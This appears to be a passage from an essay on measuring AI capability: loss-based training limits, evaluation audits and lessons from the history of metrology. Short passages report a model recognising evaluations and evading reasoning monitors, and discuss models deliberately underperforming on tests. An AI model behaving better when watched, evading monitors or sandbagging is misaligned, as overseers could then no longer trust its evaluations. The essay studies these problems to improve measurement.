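This would raise a loss of 0.76 to about 0.83. An inspector would notice the trick from the loss for each token, but not from the average alone.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit only on pretraining would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

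Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: the capability of the fully trained model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These three cover far more of what a safety limit is meant to control. But they are harder to measure than loss, and each would need an agreed procedure before companies could compare results.

### How much progress does loss miss?

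Ivanov estimated how fast models improve when their loss stays the same. The data came from 19 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and run, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the loss of the pretrained model behind each one and fitted a straight-line relation:

Epoch score = constant + b × loss + g × release date

The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores. The value of g was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0, so the formula predicts that a model released a year after another with the same loss will score about 7 points higher. The best open-weight models were improving by 13.3 points a year in total. Capability at a fixed loss was therefore rising 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier (6.9/13.3), with an interval of 35% to 75%.

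If the same holds for the leading companies' models, a limit on loss could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it does. The 19 models come from a period when developers were free to improve both stages of training, and under a limit they would put more work into the stage it didn't cover. The figure also depends on the spacing of the Epoch scale, because "half the pace" means half as many index points a year. In addition, g includes anything else that improved scores over time, such as training aimed at the benchmarks.

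Even so, these losses are easier to check than either company's. Ivanov published the code and measured every model on the same text, all of it written after the models' training data ended. Ivanov could not publish the text because of copyright, but offers it on request.

### What else can change the figure

Metrologists replaced the prototype kilogram by using an unchanging constant, a theory that linked it to mass, independent experiments, and an overlap with the old standard. An overlap is easy to arrange for loss because a stored model doesn't wear as a metal weight does. A developer that adopts a new test text can run its old models on both texts, even years later. OpenAI's published figure for GPT-3.5 comes from its current main test set.

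A stored text does not change, but a model's loss on it can change for reasons other than better prediction. One reason is a change of tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. Suppose two models use different tokenisers, one of which divides a document into 250 tokens and the other into 200. If both models predict the document equally well, with a total surprise of 250, their losses per token are 1.00 and 1.25.

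Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's curve may not correct for a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokeniser divided the test code into just 3% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would equal about 0.877 with the old one. Its improvement on GPT-4 would be about 0.033 instead of 0.006, and the long flat stretch in the curve would be partly an artefact. Developers can avoid the problem by dividing the total surprise by the number of characters, which does not depend on the tokeniser. Ivanov's losses include a correction of this kind.

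Leaked text is a more serious problem. If a model has memorised 5% of the test text and predicts the rest as well as before, its loss falls by about 5%. Without any new capability, its loss could fall from 0.80 to 0.76, the level at which OpenAI's model began solving open mathematical problems. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* explains that the training data of models trained on much of the internet often contains benchmark questions or close variants, so OpenAI preferred internal tests. Private code reduces the risk of a leak, but it also prevents anyone else from repeating the measurement.

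The choice of text also matters. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that newer models train on more code, so a test on code may exaggerate their progress. Ivanov got similar results with code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, which suggests the effect is small for open-weight models, although individual datasets agreed less well. Ord also suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, because OpenAI admits that it has little held-out text.

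A single average can conceal uneven performance across subjects. *Paloma* (2023) is a benchmark that measures how well models predict text from 585 sources, including the *New York Times* and a Reddit forum on depression. It found that models trained only on a general web crawl predicted many kinds of text inconsistently. Two fair choices of test text could therefore rank the same models differently.

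How much a given improvement means depends on how unpredictable the test text is, which nobody knows. Suppose a model's loss falls from 0.80 to 0.70. The model has removed a quarter of its avoidable loss if the lowest possible loss is 0.40, but two-thirds if it is 0.65. Cornelißen points out that near the lowest possible loss, small improvements in loss would correspond to large advances.

### No equation links loss to capability

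The Kibble balance works because an equation connects the Planck constant to mass. No comparable equation connects loss to capability, and a simple example shows why one would be hard to find. Suppose a test text has 1,000 tokens, and one of them is the answer to a difficult mathematical problem. A model that learns to solve the problem raises the probability of that token from 1% to 90%, which reduces the average loss by:

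ln(0.90 / 0.01) / 1,000 = 0.0045

A model that learns a convention for formatting code might raise the probability of 25 ordinary tokens from 50% to 60%. Its loss would fall by almost exactly the same amount, 25 × ln(0.60 / 0.50) / 1,000 = 0.0046. The loss measures how much prediction improved but not what the model learned. Cornelißen also cites research from Google DeepMind showing that lower perplexity does not guarantee a better model.

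Researchers can replace the missing theory with an observed trend, as Pachocki does. But the trend might not continue at losses that no model has reached, and Pachocki does not know which capabilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. According to Cornelißen, Pachocki thinks it is possible that nobody is testing for them today.

The lack of a theory also limits what an independent check can show. When two experiments gave different values for the Planck constant, at least one contained an error, but if GPT-4.5 does better on loss and o3 does better on Anthropic's index, both results can be right because they measure different things. Loss needs to be checked against other measurements of loss, but OpenAI and Anthropic have each published the losses of their own models on their own text.

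### Making a loss traceable

To make a company's loss figure traceable, developers would first need a shared reference, such as a text that an independent body writes or collects and keeps sealed. *Paloma* is a partial precedent. It offers every developer the same test text and groups results by whether developers followed its rules, such as removing that text from their training data. But the text is available to researchers, so the comparison depends on developers following those rules.

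To test an unreleased model on a sealed text, either the company must let the independent body run the model, or the body must send the company the text. Following the BIPM's way of protecting its metal standards, the body could use one portion of the text for routine tests and keep another in reserve. If older models have the same loss on both portions, but a new model has a loss of 0.70 on the routine portion and 0.76 on the reserve, the routine portion has probably leaked.

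The body would also have to set a standard procedure, which includes measuring loss per character, giving each model the same amount of preceding text, and testing it at the same stage of training. Each result would then need an uncertainty budget like a clock's, which might include these entries.

| Source of error | How to find its size |
|---|---|
| Limited amount of text | Compare results from separate portions |
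| Leaked text | Compare the routine portion with the reserve |
| Amount of preceding text | Repeat the test with more and less |
| Differences in equipment and software | Run the same stored model in several laboratories |
| Unusual formatting or suppressed tokens | Examine the loss token by token |

Laboratories could compare their procedures by measuring the same open-weight models on the same text. The models would serve the same purpose as the mass standards that national laboratories send to the BIPM. Since the model files are identical, any difference in the results would come from the procedure. OpenAI and Anthropic could start sooner by each measuring the same set of open-weight models on its own private code and publishing the results. Others could then estimate how a loss on one company's scale relates to a loss on the other's, if the relation is regular enough.

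This comparison would reveal mistakes in a laboratory's procedure, but not whether a company had submitted a deliberately altered version of its own model. Metrologists seldom deal with participants who want their instruments to look worse than they are. An evaluator enforcing a limit would need access to the company's records to confirm that the model tested is the one the company goes on to train and use.

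The resulting figure could show how much better one model predicts the sealed text than another. Showing that the better predictor is also more capable would require a separate argument.

### What an outside evaluator can verify today

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining how fast the company's models were improving. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

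METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the rate were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. The estimate relied partly on Anthropic's index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave values from 1.1 to 2.9.

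Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR offered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The first explanation would mean that some of the apparent acceleration was an error in the baseline. A common reference might have helped METR choose between the two explanations.

Readers cannot repeat most of this work. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details were confidential and might help competitors make faster progress. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its own findings depended on the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.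 It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

Private access allowed METR to correct the impression left by a public statement. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put the central estimate just below 2 in the private version and considered it plausible that the true factor was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless when uncertainties are as wide as those in METR's own estimate. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed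 that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR's assessment was closer to an audit than to a comparison of kilograms. When the BIPM compares kilograms, it measures every laboratory's weights on its own machine and publishes the results, so anyone can recalculate the average. METR checked how Anthropic interpreted its data, but the index scores came from Anthropic's instrument. The public cannot see the evidence, so it has to rely on METR's judgement.

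Commercial secrecy is also an obstacle to a shared loss figure, though perhaps not a permanent one. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's losses would show competitors more clearly where it stood, but judged the need for shared safety measures more important. Anthropic released its own curve twelve days later.

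## Does agreement show accuracy, and does the answer carry over to AI?

If OpenAI, Anthropic and an outside body all measured the same models and got the same figures, they could still share an error or all be measuring something other than capability. Metrologists have a similar worry about their highest standards, which they trust partly because the standards agree with one another. Philosophers have argued for more than a century about what such agreement shows, and temperature is one of their main examples.

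### A thermometer to check the thermometer

A mercury thermometer shows the length of a column of mercury, and its user needs a rule that converts length into temperature. Checking the rule requires comparing lengths with known temperatures, but finding those temperatures takes a thermometer. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on a 2004 book by the philosopher Hasok Chang, describes this as a general problem. To measure a quantity X, people observe another quantity Y and apply a law, X = f(Y), but they can test the law only if they already know both X and Y. Philosophers call this the coordination problem.

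Marking the freezing and boiling points of water on each thermometer does not solve the problem. If instrument makers divide the space between the marks into 100 equal parts, thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water agree at 0 and 100 but not in between. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26.

Even the boiling point of water is hard to determine precisely. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) describes how the eighteenth-century natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air. The water then reached 112.2 °C before it boiled explosively.

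De Luc tried to find the best thermometer liquid by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, which should give a temperature halfway between the two, or 40 degrees on a scale where water freezes at 0 and boils at 80. Mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so De Luc preferred mercury. But the test was valid only if water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixture would be hotter than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy's that it would be cooler. Nobody could decide between the theories without a thermometer they already trusted.

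In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault set a more modest test, which he called comparability. If a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, all thermometers of that type must at least agree. Regnault compared mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass. They all agreed at 100 °C, and the table gives their readings at three higher temperatures measured with an air thermometer.

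| Glass of the mercury thermometer | Air thermometer at 200 °C | At 250 °C | At 350 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal | 201.25 | 253.00 | 360.50 |
| Ordinary | 199.70 | 250.05 | 354.00 |
| Green | 200.80 | 251.85 | – |
| Swedish | 200.50 | 251.44 | – |

At the highest temperature, two mercury thermometers differed by 6.5 degrees. Regnault then compared two air thermometers, one filled with much thinner air than the other. They stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 °C. The air thermometers agreed more closely than the mercury ones, and Regnault needed no theory of heat to show this.

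Regnault's air thermometers contained mercury thermometers, which measured the temperature of the air in the thin connecting tubes. This apparent circularity was not a serious problem, because the tubes held so little air that an error there had little effect, and because Regnault was checking only whether the final readings agreed.

Regnault's test still relied on one assumption, that a body cannot have two temperatures at once. Chang calls this the principle of single value. It means that two thermometers that disagree cannot both be right, but agreement does not show that either is right. If every air thermometer had read 150 when the true temperature was 155, Regnault's test would not have revealed the error. The test also could not have chosen between two types of thermometer that each passed but disagreed with each other.

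Theory later provided further support. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the theory of heat engines to define temperature without relying on any particular substance. According to *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, a nineteenth-century paper, experiments by Thomson and James Joule showed that Regnault's air thermometers agreed in practice with the new scale.

### What agreement is supposed to show

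The physicist Ernst Mach thought Regnault's question had no true answer. Until people choose a standard fluid, Mach argued, "equal intervals of temperature" has no definite meaning, so no fluid can expand more evenly than another. Hans Reichenbach supported this view, called conventionalism, with an argument about length. Suppose a force stretches all objects by the same proportion when they move from one place to another. Measuring rods would stretch too, so no measurement could detect the force. Reichenbach concluded that "a rod keeps its length when moved" is a rule people adopt, not a fact they discover.

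Conventionalism explains how measurement can begin without a prior standard, but it does not easily explain why standards improve. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, objects that conventionalists treat a change of standard as an arbitrary shift in how people use a word, although the choice of air rested on detailed experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* adds the realist objection that if a quantity has no value apart from the chosen procedure, it is hard to say what scientists mean by an error, or why they work to reduce errors.

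Chang offers a different account, which he calls epistemic iteration. People start with a standard they know to be imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. People first judged temperature by touch, and simple thermometers later corrected that judgment by showing that caves are warmer in summer than in winter, although they feel cooler. Henry Cavendish measured the freezing point of mercury by assuming that mercury contracts regularly until it freezes. Claude Pouillet later measured it with an air thermometer, an electrical thermometer and several alcohol thermometers, and the results converged on about −40 °C. None of these instruments could be fully justified on its own, but their agreement supported each of them.

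Poor instruments may also agree with one another. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank. Critics who used other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool, objected that his temperatures were far too high. Chang, quoted by NYU, judged that each of the critics' methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength "was in their agreement with each other". The critics turned out to be right about Wedgwood's temperatures, but they could not have known this from the agreement alone.

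Tal's own account requires more than agreement. Teller's *Measurement Accuracy Realism* quotes Tal's test for whether stated uncertainties are adequate. Several sufficiently different ways of measuring a quantity must agree to within their uncertainties, and those uncertainties must come from sound models of each measuring process. Without the second requirement, anyone could produce agreement by stating a huge uncertainty. Metrologists did something milder when they enlarged the uncertainties of the Planck constant experiments until the results agreed. The enlarged uncertainties no longer came from a model of any instrument.

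*Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (Isaac, 2019) makes a stronger claim, that successful measurement reveals fixed points in the world. Its main example is Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of substance. Jean Perrin calculated it from the jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid, and Robert Millikan from the electric charge on drops of oil. Their values were similar, even though the jiggling Perrin used as evidence interfered with Millikan's experiment. Both experiments assumed that matter consists of particles, so their agreement is weak evidence for that assumption, but it is stronger evidence for the number, which neither experiment assumed.

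Isaac also argues that measurements become more precise, with repeated readings clustering more tightly, only if the thing measured is stable. Astronomers can make their categories tidier by deciding that Pluto is not a planet, but physicists can't bring two readings closer together by redefining the distance between 4.1 and 4.2.

Teller doubts that there is a single true value for the readings to approach. For example, the speed of sound in the Sydney Opera House at a given moment depends on whether the doors are open and whether an audience is present, and it varies from one part of the building to another. However carefully people define the quantity, the definition never gives one exact number. Teller still thinks that scientists can safely talk as if there were a true value, provided that their instruments agree as Tal requires. In laboratory work on a well-defined physical quantity,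 the vagueness is usually too small to matter, but it matters more when the definition is loose.

### What geologists learned from two clocks that disagreed

Agreement is also less informative than a disagreement that someone has explained. Bokulich, in *Calibration, Coherence, and Consilience in Radiometric Measures of Geologic Time*, examines two ways of dating volcanic rock, one based on the decay of uranium into lead and the other on the decay of potassium into argon. In the 1990s geologists used both to date the Permian extinction. The argon method gave 250.0 ± 0.2 million years and the uranium method 251.4 ± 0.3 million. The difference of 1.4 million years is about four times the combined uncertainty, √(0.2² + 0.3²) = 0.36 million.

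Geologists suspected that vast eruptions in Siberia had caused the extinction. The argon method dated the eruptions to 250.0 million years ago and the uranium method to 251.3 million, and each date matched the same method's date for the extinction. A constant error in a method shifts both dates equally, so it doesn't change their order. But a geologist who dated the extinction with argon and the eruptions with uranium would have put the eruptions 1.3 million years too early relative to the extinction.

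Bokulich separates the test for agreement from the decision about what to do when it fails. Geologists had four options:

- Adjust the argon method until it matched the uranium method.
- Look for errors in each method separately.
- Revise a background assumption. Archaeologists did this for radiocarbon dating when they found that the amount of radioactive carbon in the air had changed over time.
- Leave both methods alone because they date different events. The crystals used for uranium dating can start to form up to hundreds of thousands of years before the eruption that starts the argon clock.

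Adjusting one method to match the other would have made them agree, but the agreement would not have been evidence that either was right. Geologists therefore mostly looked for separate errors. They revised the decay rate of potassium and redated a reference mineral from Colorado using rock layers in Morocco that record known cycles in the Earth's orbit. The redating cut the argon method's uncertainty from about 2.5% to 0.25%. All argon dates in the official geological time scale became 0.64% older, and the two methods agreed much more closely. Largely as a result, a quarter of the boundaries in the time scale moved in 2012.

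The disagreements also taught geologists that lead had leaked out of some crystals, which made them look too young. Laboratories developed a chemical treatment to remove the damaged parts. Bokulich thinks the best evidence that these methods are reliable is that geologists keep finding physical causes for the discrepancies and the gaps keep shrinking.

People who evaluate AI often adjust one measure to match another, which the geologists avoided. If a developer adjusts an AI judge until its marks match those of human graders, its later agreement with them is weak evidence that either is right. Where the human graders were wrong and the judge was right, the adjustment removes the disagreement that could have revealed the graders' mistake.

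### How scientists agreed on the wrong speed of light

Metrologists tell a story about a retired sea captain in Zanzibar who fires a gun every day at noon. The captain sets his watch by the clock in the watchmaker's window, and the watchmaker sets that clock by the gun. The gun and the clock therefore always agree, however far both are from the correct time.

Scientists can fall into a subtler version of this loop without noticing. Isaac's *Escape from Zanzibar* describes how this happened with the speed of light, which is now fixed by definition at 299,792.458 kilometres per second.

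| Year | Method | Result (km/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Rotating mirror | 299,774 ± 6 |
| 1937 | Light of varying brightness | 299,771 ± 15 |
| 1940 | Light of varying brightness | 299,771 ± 10 |
| 1941 | Light of varying brightness | 299,776 ± 14 |
| 1947 | Radio waves in a metal cylinder | 299,793 ± 9 |
| 1949 | Light of varying brightness, over several kilometres | 299,796 ± 2 |
| 1949 | Radar | 299,792.4 ± 2.4 |
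| 1950 | Light of varying brightness | 299,792.7 ± 0.25 |

In the early 1940s the physicist Raymond Birge reviewed the evidence and recommended 299,776 ± 4 km/s for the speed of light. His value was off by about four times its stated uncertainty. In 1957 he noted that eight results, from six investigators using four different methods, had agreed about twice as well as their stated errors implied. He suggested that an experimenter who gets an unexpected result looks for mistakes "until he gets a result close to the accepted value" and then stops.

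The first four results in the table agree suspiciously closely. Their Birge ratio, the measure Parker used to compare caesium fountains, is about 0.2, where 1 would be normal. If the errors were independent and correctly stated, chance would produce a ratio that low only about one time in 90, although the results were not fully independent because one physicist, Anderson, obtained two of them. The laboratories may have overstated their uncertainties, but they may also have been steering towards a known answer, as Nielsen suspected in the trial run for the new kilogram.

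This episode weakens Isaac's case for fixed points, because different methods had converged on a precise but wrong value. Isaac answers that greater precision eventually exposed the error. That is true, but nobody in 1941 could have known the value was wrong. The uncertainty given for the 1935 result was also smaller than its data justified. Birge had based the ±6 on a subset of "good" observations, and using all of them would have given about ±13.

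The correction came partly from people who used the speed of light in practical work. During the Second World War, British engineers guided bombers by timing radar signals, and found that the official speed of light gave systematically wrong distances. In the United States, Carl Aslakson compared radar distances with ground surveys, which did not depend on any measurement of the speed of light. He could not find a fault in the equipment, and worked backwards to the speed that would make the distances match. Mary Jane Camplair had independently calculated nearly the same speed for the Army Map Service.

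Experimenters can now protect themselves by blinding, which means hiding the result from the people who analyse the data. This prevents analysts from stopping at the expected answer, because they cannot tell how close they are to it. When a team at Fermilab in the United States measured the muon, a short-lived particle, an outsider changed the rate of the experiment's clock by a small secret amount. Six groups then analysed the data, each with a further secret shift added in software. The groups finalised their results before anyone removed the software shifts, and the team decided to publish before learning the clock's true rate.

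Much the same method would work for AI. Evaluators could hide the models' names and add a secret amount to each score until they had decided which questions to exclude and how to handle failed runs. Otherwise, they may look for faults in the test only when a new flagship model scores badly.

### The experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins argued in *Changing Order* (1985) that experiments are especially hard to judge when nobody knows what the right result is. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting gravitational waves, which are ripples in space, with large aluminium bars. Other groups built detectors and found nothing. To tell which detectors were good, scientists had to know whether the waves were there, but they needed a good detector to find that out. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress, and concluded that scientists break out of it partly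 through social processes such as reputation and persuasion.

Allan Franklin, a physicist and historian of science, replied that Weber's critics had better evidence than this. They sent pulses of known energy into their bars and confirmed that the detectors registered them. Weber argued that real waves might last longer than these pulses, and that his method of analysis was better at finding them. Critics tried his method on their own data and still found nothing. They also discovered that a mix-up over time zones had led Weber to report simultaneous signals from two detectors whose recordings were more than four hours apart.

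Franklin's reply is convincing here, because the time-zone mistake was a mistake whether or not gravitational waves existed. But Weber's objection shows that checking an instrument with artificial signals has a limit, because they may be easier to detect than real ones. Evaluators who plant errors in correct answers to test an AI judge face the same objection.

AI benchmarks have their own regress. Developers often support a new benchmark by showing that it ranks existing models in the expected order. If it ranks a supposedly weaker model first, either the benchmark or the expectation is wrong. A developer who always blames the benchmark will end up with benchmarks that all agree and never show a surprising difference between models.

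### A weight does not know that it is on a scale

Some of these methods carry over to AI without any theory of capability. Evaluators can apply Regnault's test by writing two sets of questions to the same specification and checking whether both show the same gap between an old system and a new one. A gap of 10 points on both sets is at least reproducible, but if the gap is 10 points on one set and 2 on the other, evaluators should not report a gain in capability.

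But Regnault's thermometers could not learn from earlier tests, whereas an AI system can. If it has trained on one of two sets of test questions, the gap between its scores on them reveals the leak. If it has trained on both, the scores will agree even though both are too high.

A system may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6.2 Astra model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated, a finding Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It took fewer improper actions than the earlier GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's simulated workplace tasks, but we cannot tell from the lower count alone whether it had become better behaved or better at spotting simulations.

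Suppose that two systems behave properly in 99% of the situations they recognise as tests and 90% of those they do not. The old system recognises 20% of tests and the new one recognises 70%. Their scores are then:

old system: 0.2 × 99% + 0.8 × 90% = 91.8%

new system: 0.7 × 99% + 0.3 × 90% = 96.3%

The score rises by 4.5 points although neither system behaves better in real use. Ten more tests would not help if the systems recognised those equally often, because all the tests would share an error and therefore agree.

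Recognising a test is less of a problem for measuring capability. A system cannot prove a theorem beyond its ability just by recognising that it is being tested, so a success is still good evidence. A failure is weaker evidence, because a system that recognises a test could deliberately do badly. The measured gain between an old system and a new one would be too large if only the old one held back, and too small or absent if only the new one did.

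### No theory of capability

Regnault could treat a disagreement between thermometers as an error because a body has only one temperature. Capability may not be a single quantity, so evaluators can't assume that one of two conflicting results is wrong. For example, GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores lower on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. When uranium and argon dating gave different ages, geologists knew enough about how crystals form to say how much of the gap to expect. Nobody can yet predict how far two sound measures of capability should differ.

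Tal's requirement for sound models is also hard to meet, because evaluators have no accepted theory from which to write an uncertainty budget for capability. They know that a score depends on the wording of the instructions, the available tools and the number of attempts, and they can vary each and record the effect, much as physicists vary the density of atoms in a fountain clock. But physicists know that they want the frequency at zero density, because the definition of the second refers to an undisturbed atom. Capability has no comparable definition to specify which instructions or how many attempts to use. If a model solves 40% of problems in one attempt and 70% when allowed a hundred, evaluators therefore can't treat the difference as an error in either figure.

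Teller's problem is much larger here, because specifying a model's capability differently could reverse a ranking, whereas for the speed of sound in a hall it only changes the answer slightly. Evaluators can avoid much of the vagueness by measuring something narrower, such as the share of a fixed set of problems that a model solves in one attempt with stated tools. The result is then clear, but it may not represent capability in general.

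Isaac's argument from precision is also much weaker for AI. It depends on a scale whose spacing people can't adjust to suit the results. The designers of a capability index set its spacing by choosing a curve, so two indices might agree closely on the size of a gain only because they use the same curve.

### What psychologists do without a theory

Psychologists have measured attributes such as intelligence and anxiety for decades without an agreed theory of how they work, so AI capability may also be measurable without one. They use a process called construct validation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a construct as an abstract representation of an attribute that nobody can observe directly. Researchers predict how different measures should behave if they all reflect that attribute, then check the predictions. For example, two tests of reading ability should give similar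 rankings, and a reading course should raise scores on both. The tests should also agree with each other more closely than either agrees with a test of something else, such as eyesight.

AI evaluators could do the same. If a set of benchmarks measures programming ability, a model's scores on them should predict its performance on new programming work better than its scores on history benchmarks do. Each successful prediction adds some support, and a failure shows that the benchmarks measure something else. This is close to Chang's iteration, since the concept and the tests improve together.

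However, two benchmarks can correlate without measuring the same thing. Among children aged 3 to 15, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age. Similarly, newer AI models tend to be larger and better trained than older ones, so almost any two benchmarks will correlate across models released over several years. Comparing models released at about the same time is a fairer test of whether the benchmarks measure the same thing.

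Denny Borsboom considers a test valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause the differences in scores. A benchmark whose scores rise because developers trained on similar questions would fail this standard, even if it correlated perfectly with other benchmarks. Anna Alexandrova accepts construct validation in principle but criticises how researchers use it to measure well-being. They often avoid saying what well-being is and rely on the everyday beliefs of the people who answer the questionnaires. Without a substantive account of the attribute, Alexandrova argues, validation becomes a narrow technical exercise. The same criticism applies to reports that define "general capability" only as whatever a set of benchmarks has in common.

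Joel Michell makes the more basic objection that psychologists have assumed the attributes they measure are quantities, with meaningful differences and ratios, and have made no serious attempt to test this. Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh reply that item response theory, the method behind the Epoch index, provides such a test. Researchers assume that the attribute is a quantity, derive the pattern of answers this implies, and reject the assumption if the answers don't fit.

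In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, so the questions should have the same order of difficulty for everyone. AI systems do not fit this pattern perfectly. Claude and Gemini models, for example, have different strengths. A single number is a useful approximation of capability, but the evidence suggests that capability is not strictly one quantity.

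Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt discuss concepts of this kind, such as poverty and the quality of a PhD programme, which have fuzzy boundaries and mean different things in different settings. They argue that measuring them on a single scale loses part of their meaning, and that researchers should use a table of separate indicators or choose different measures for different purposes. An evaluator who did this for AI could report that a new system is better at programming and worse at summarising. Whether the system is more capable overall would then depend on its intended use.
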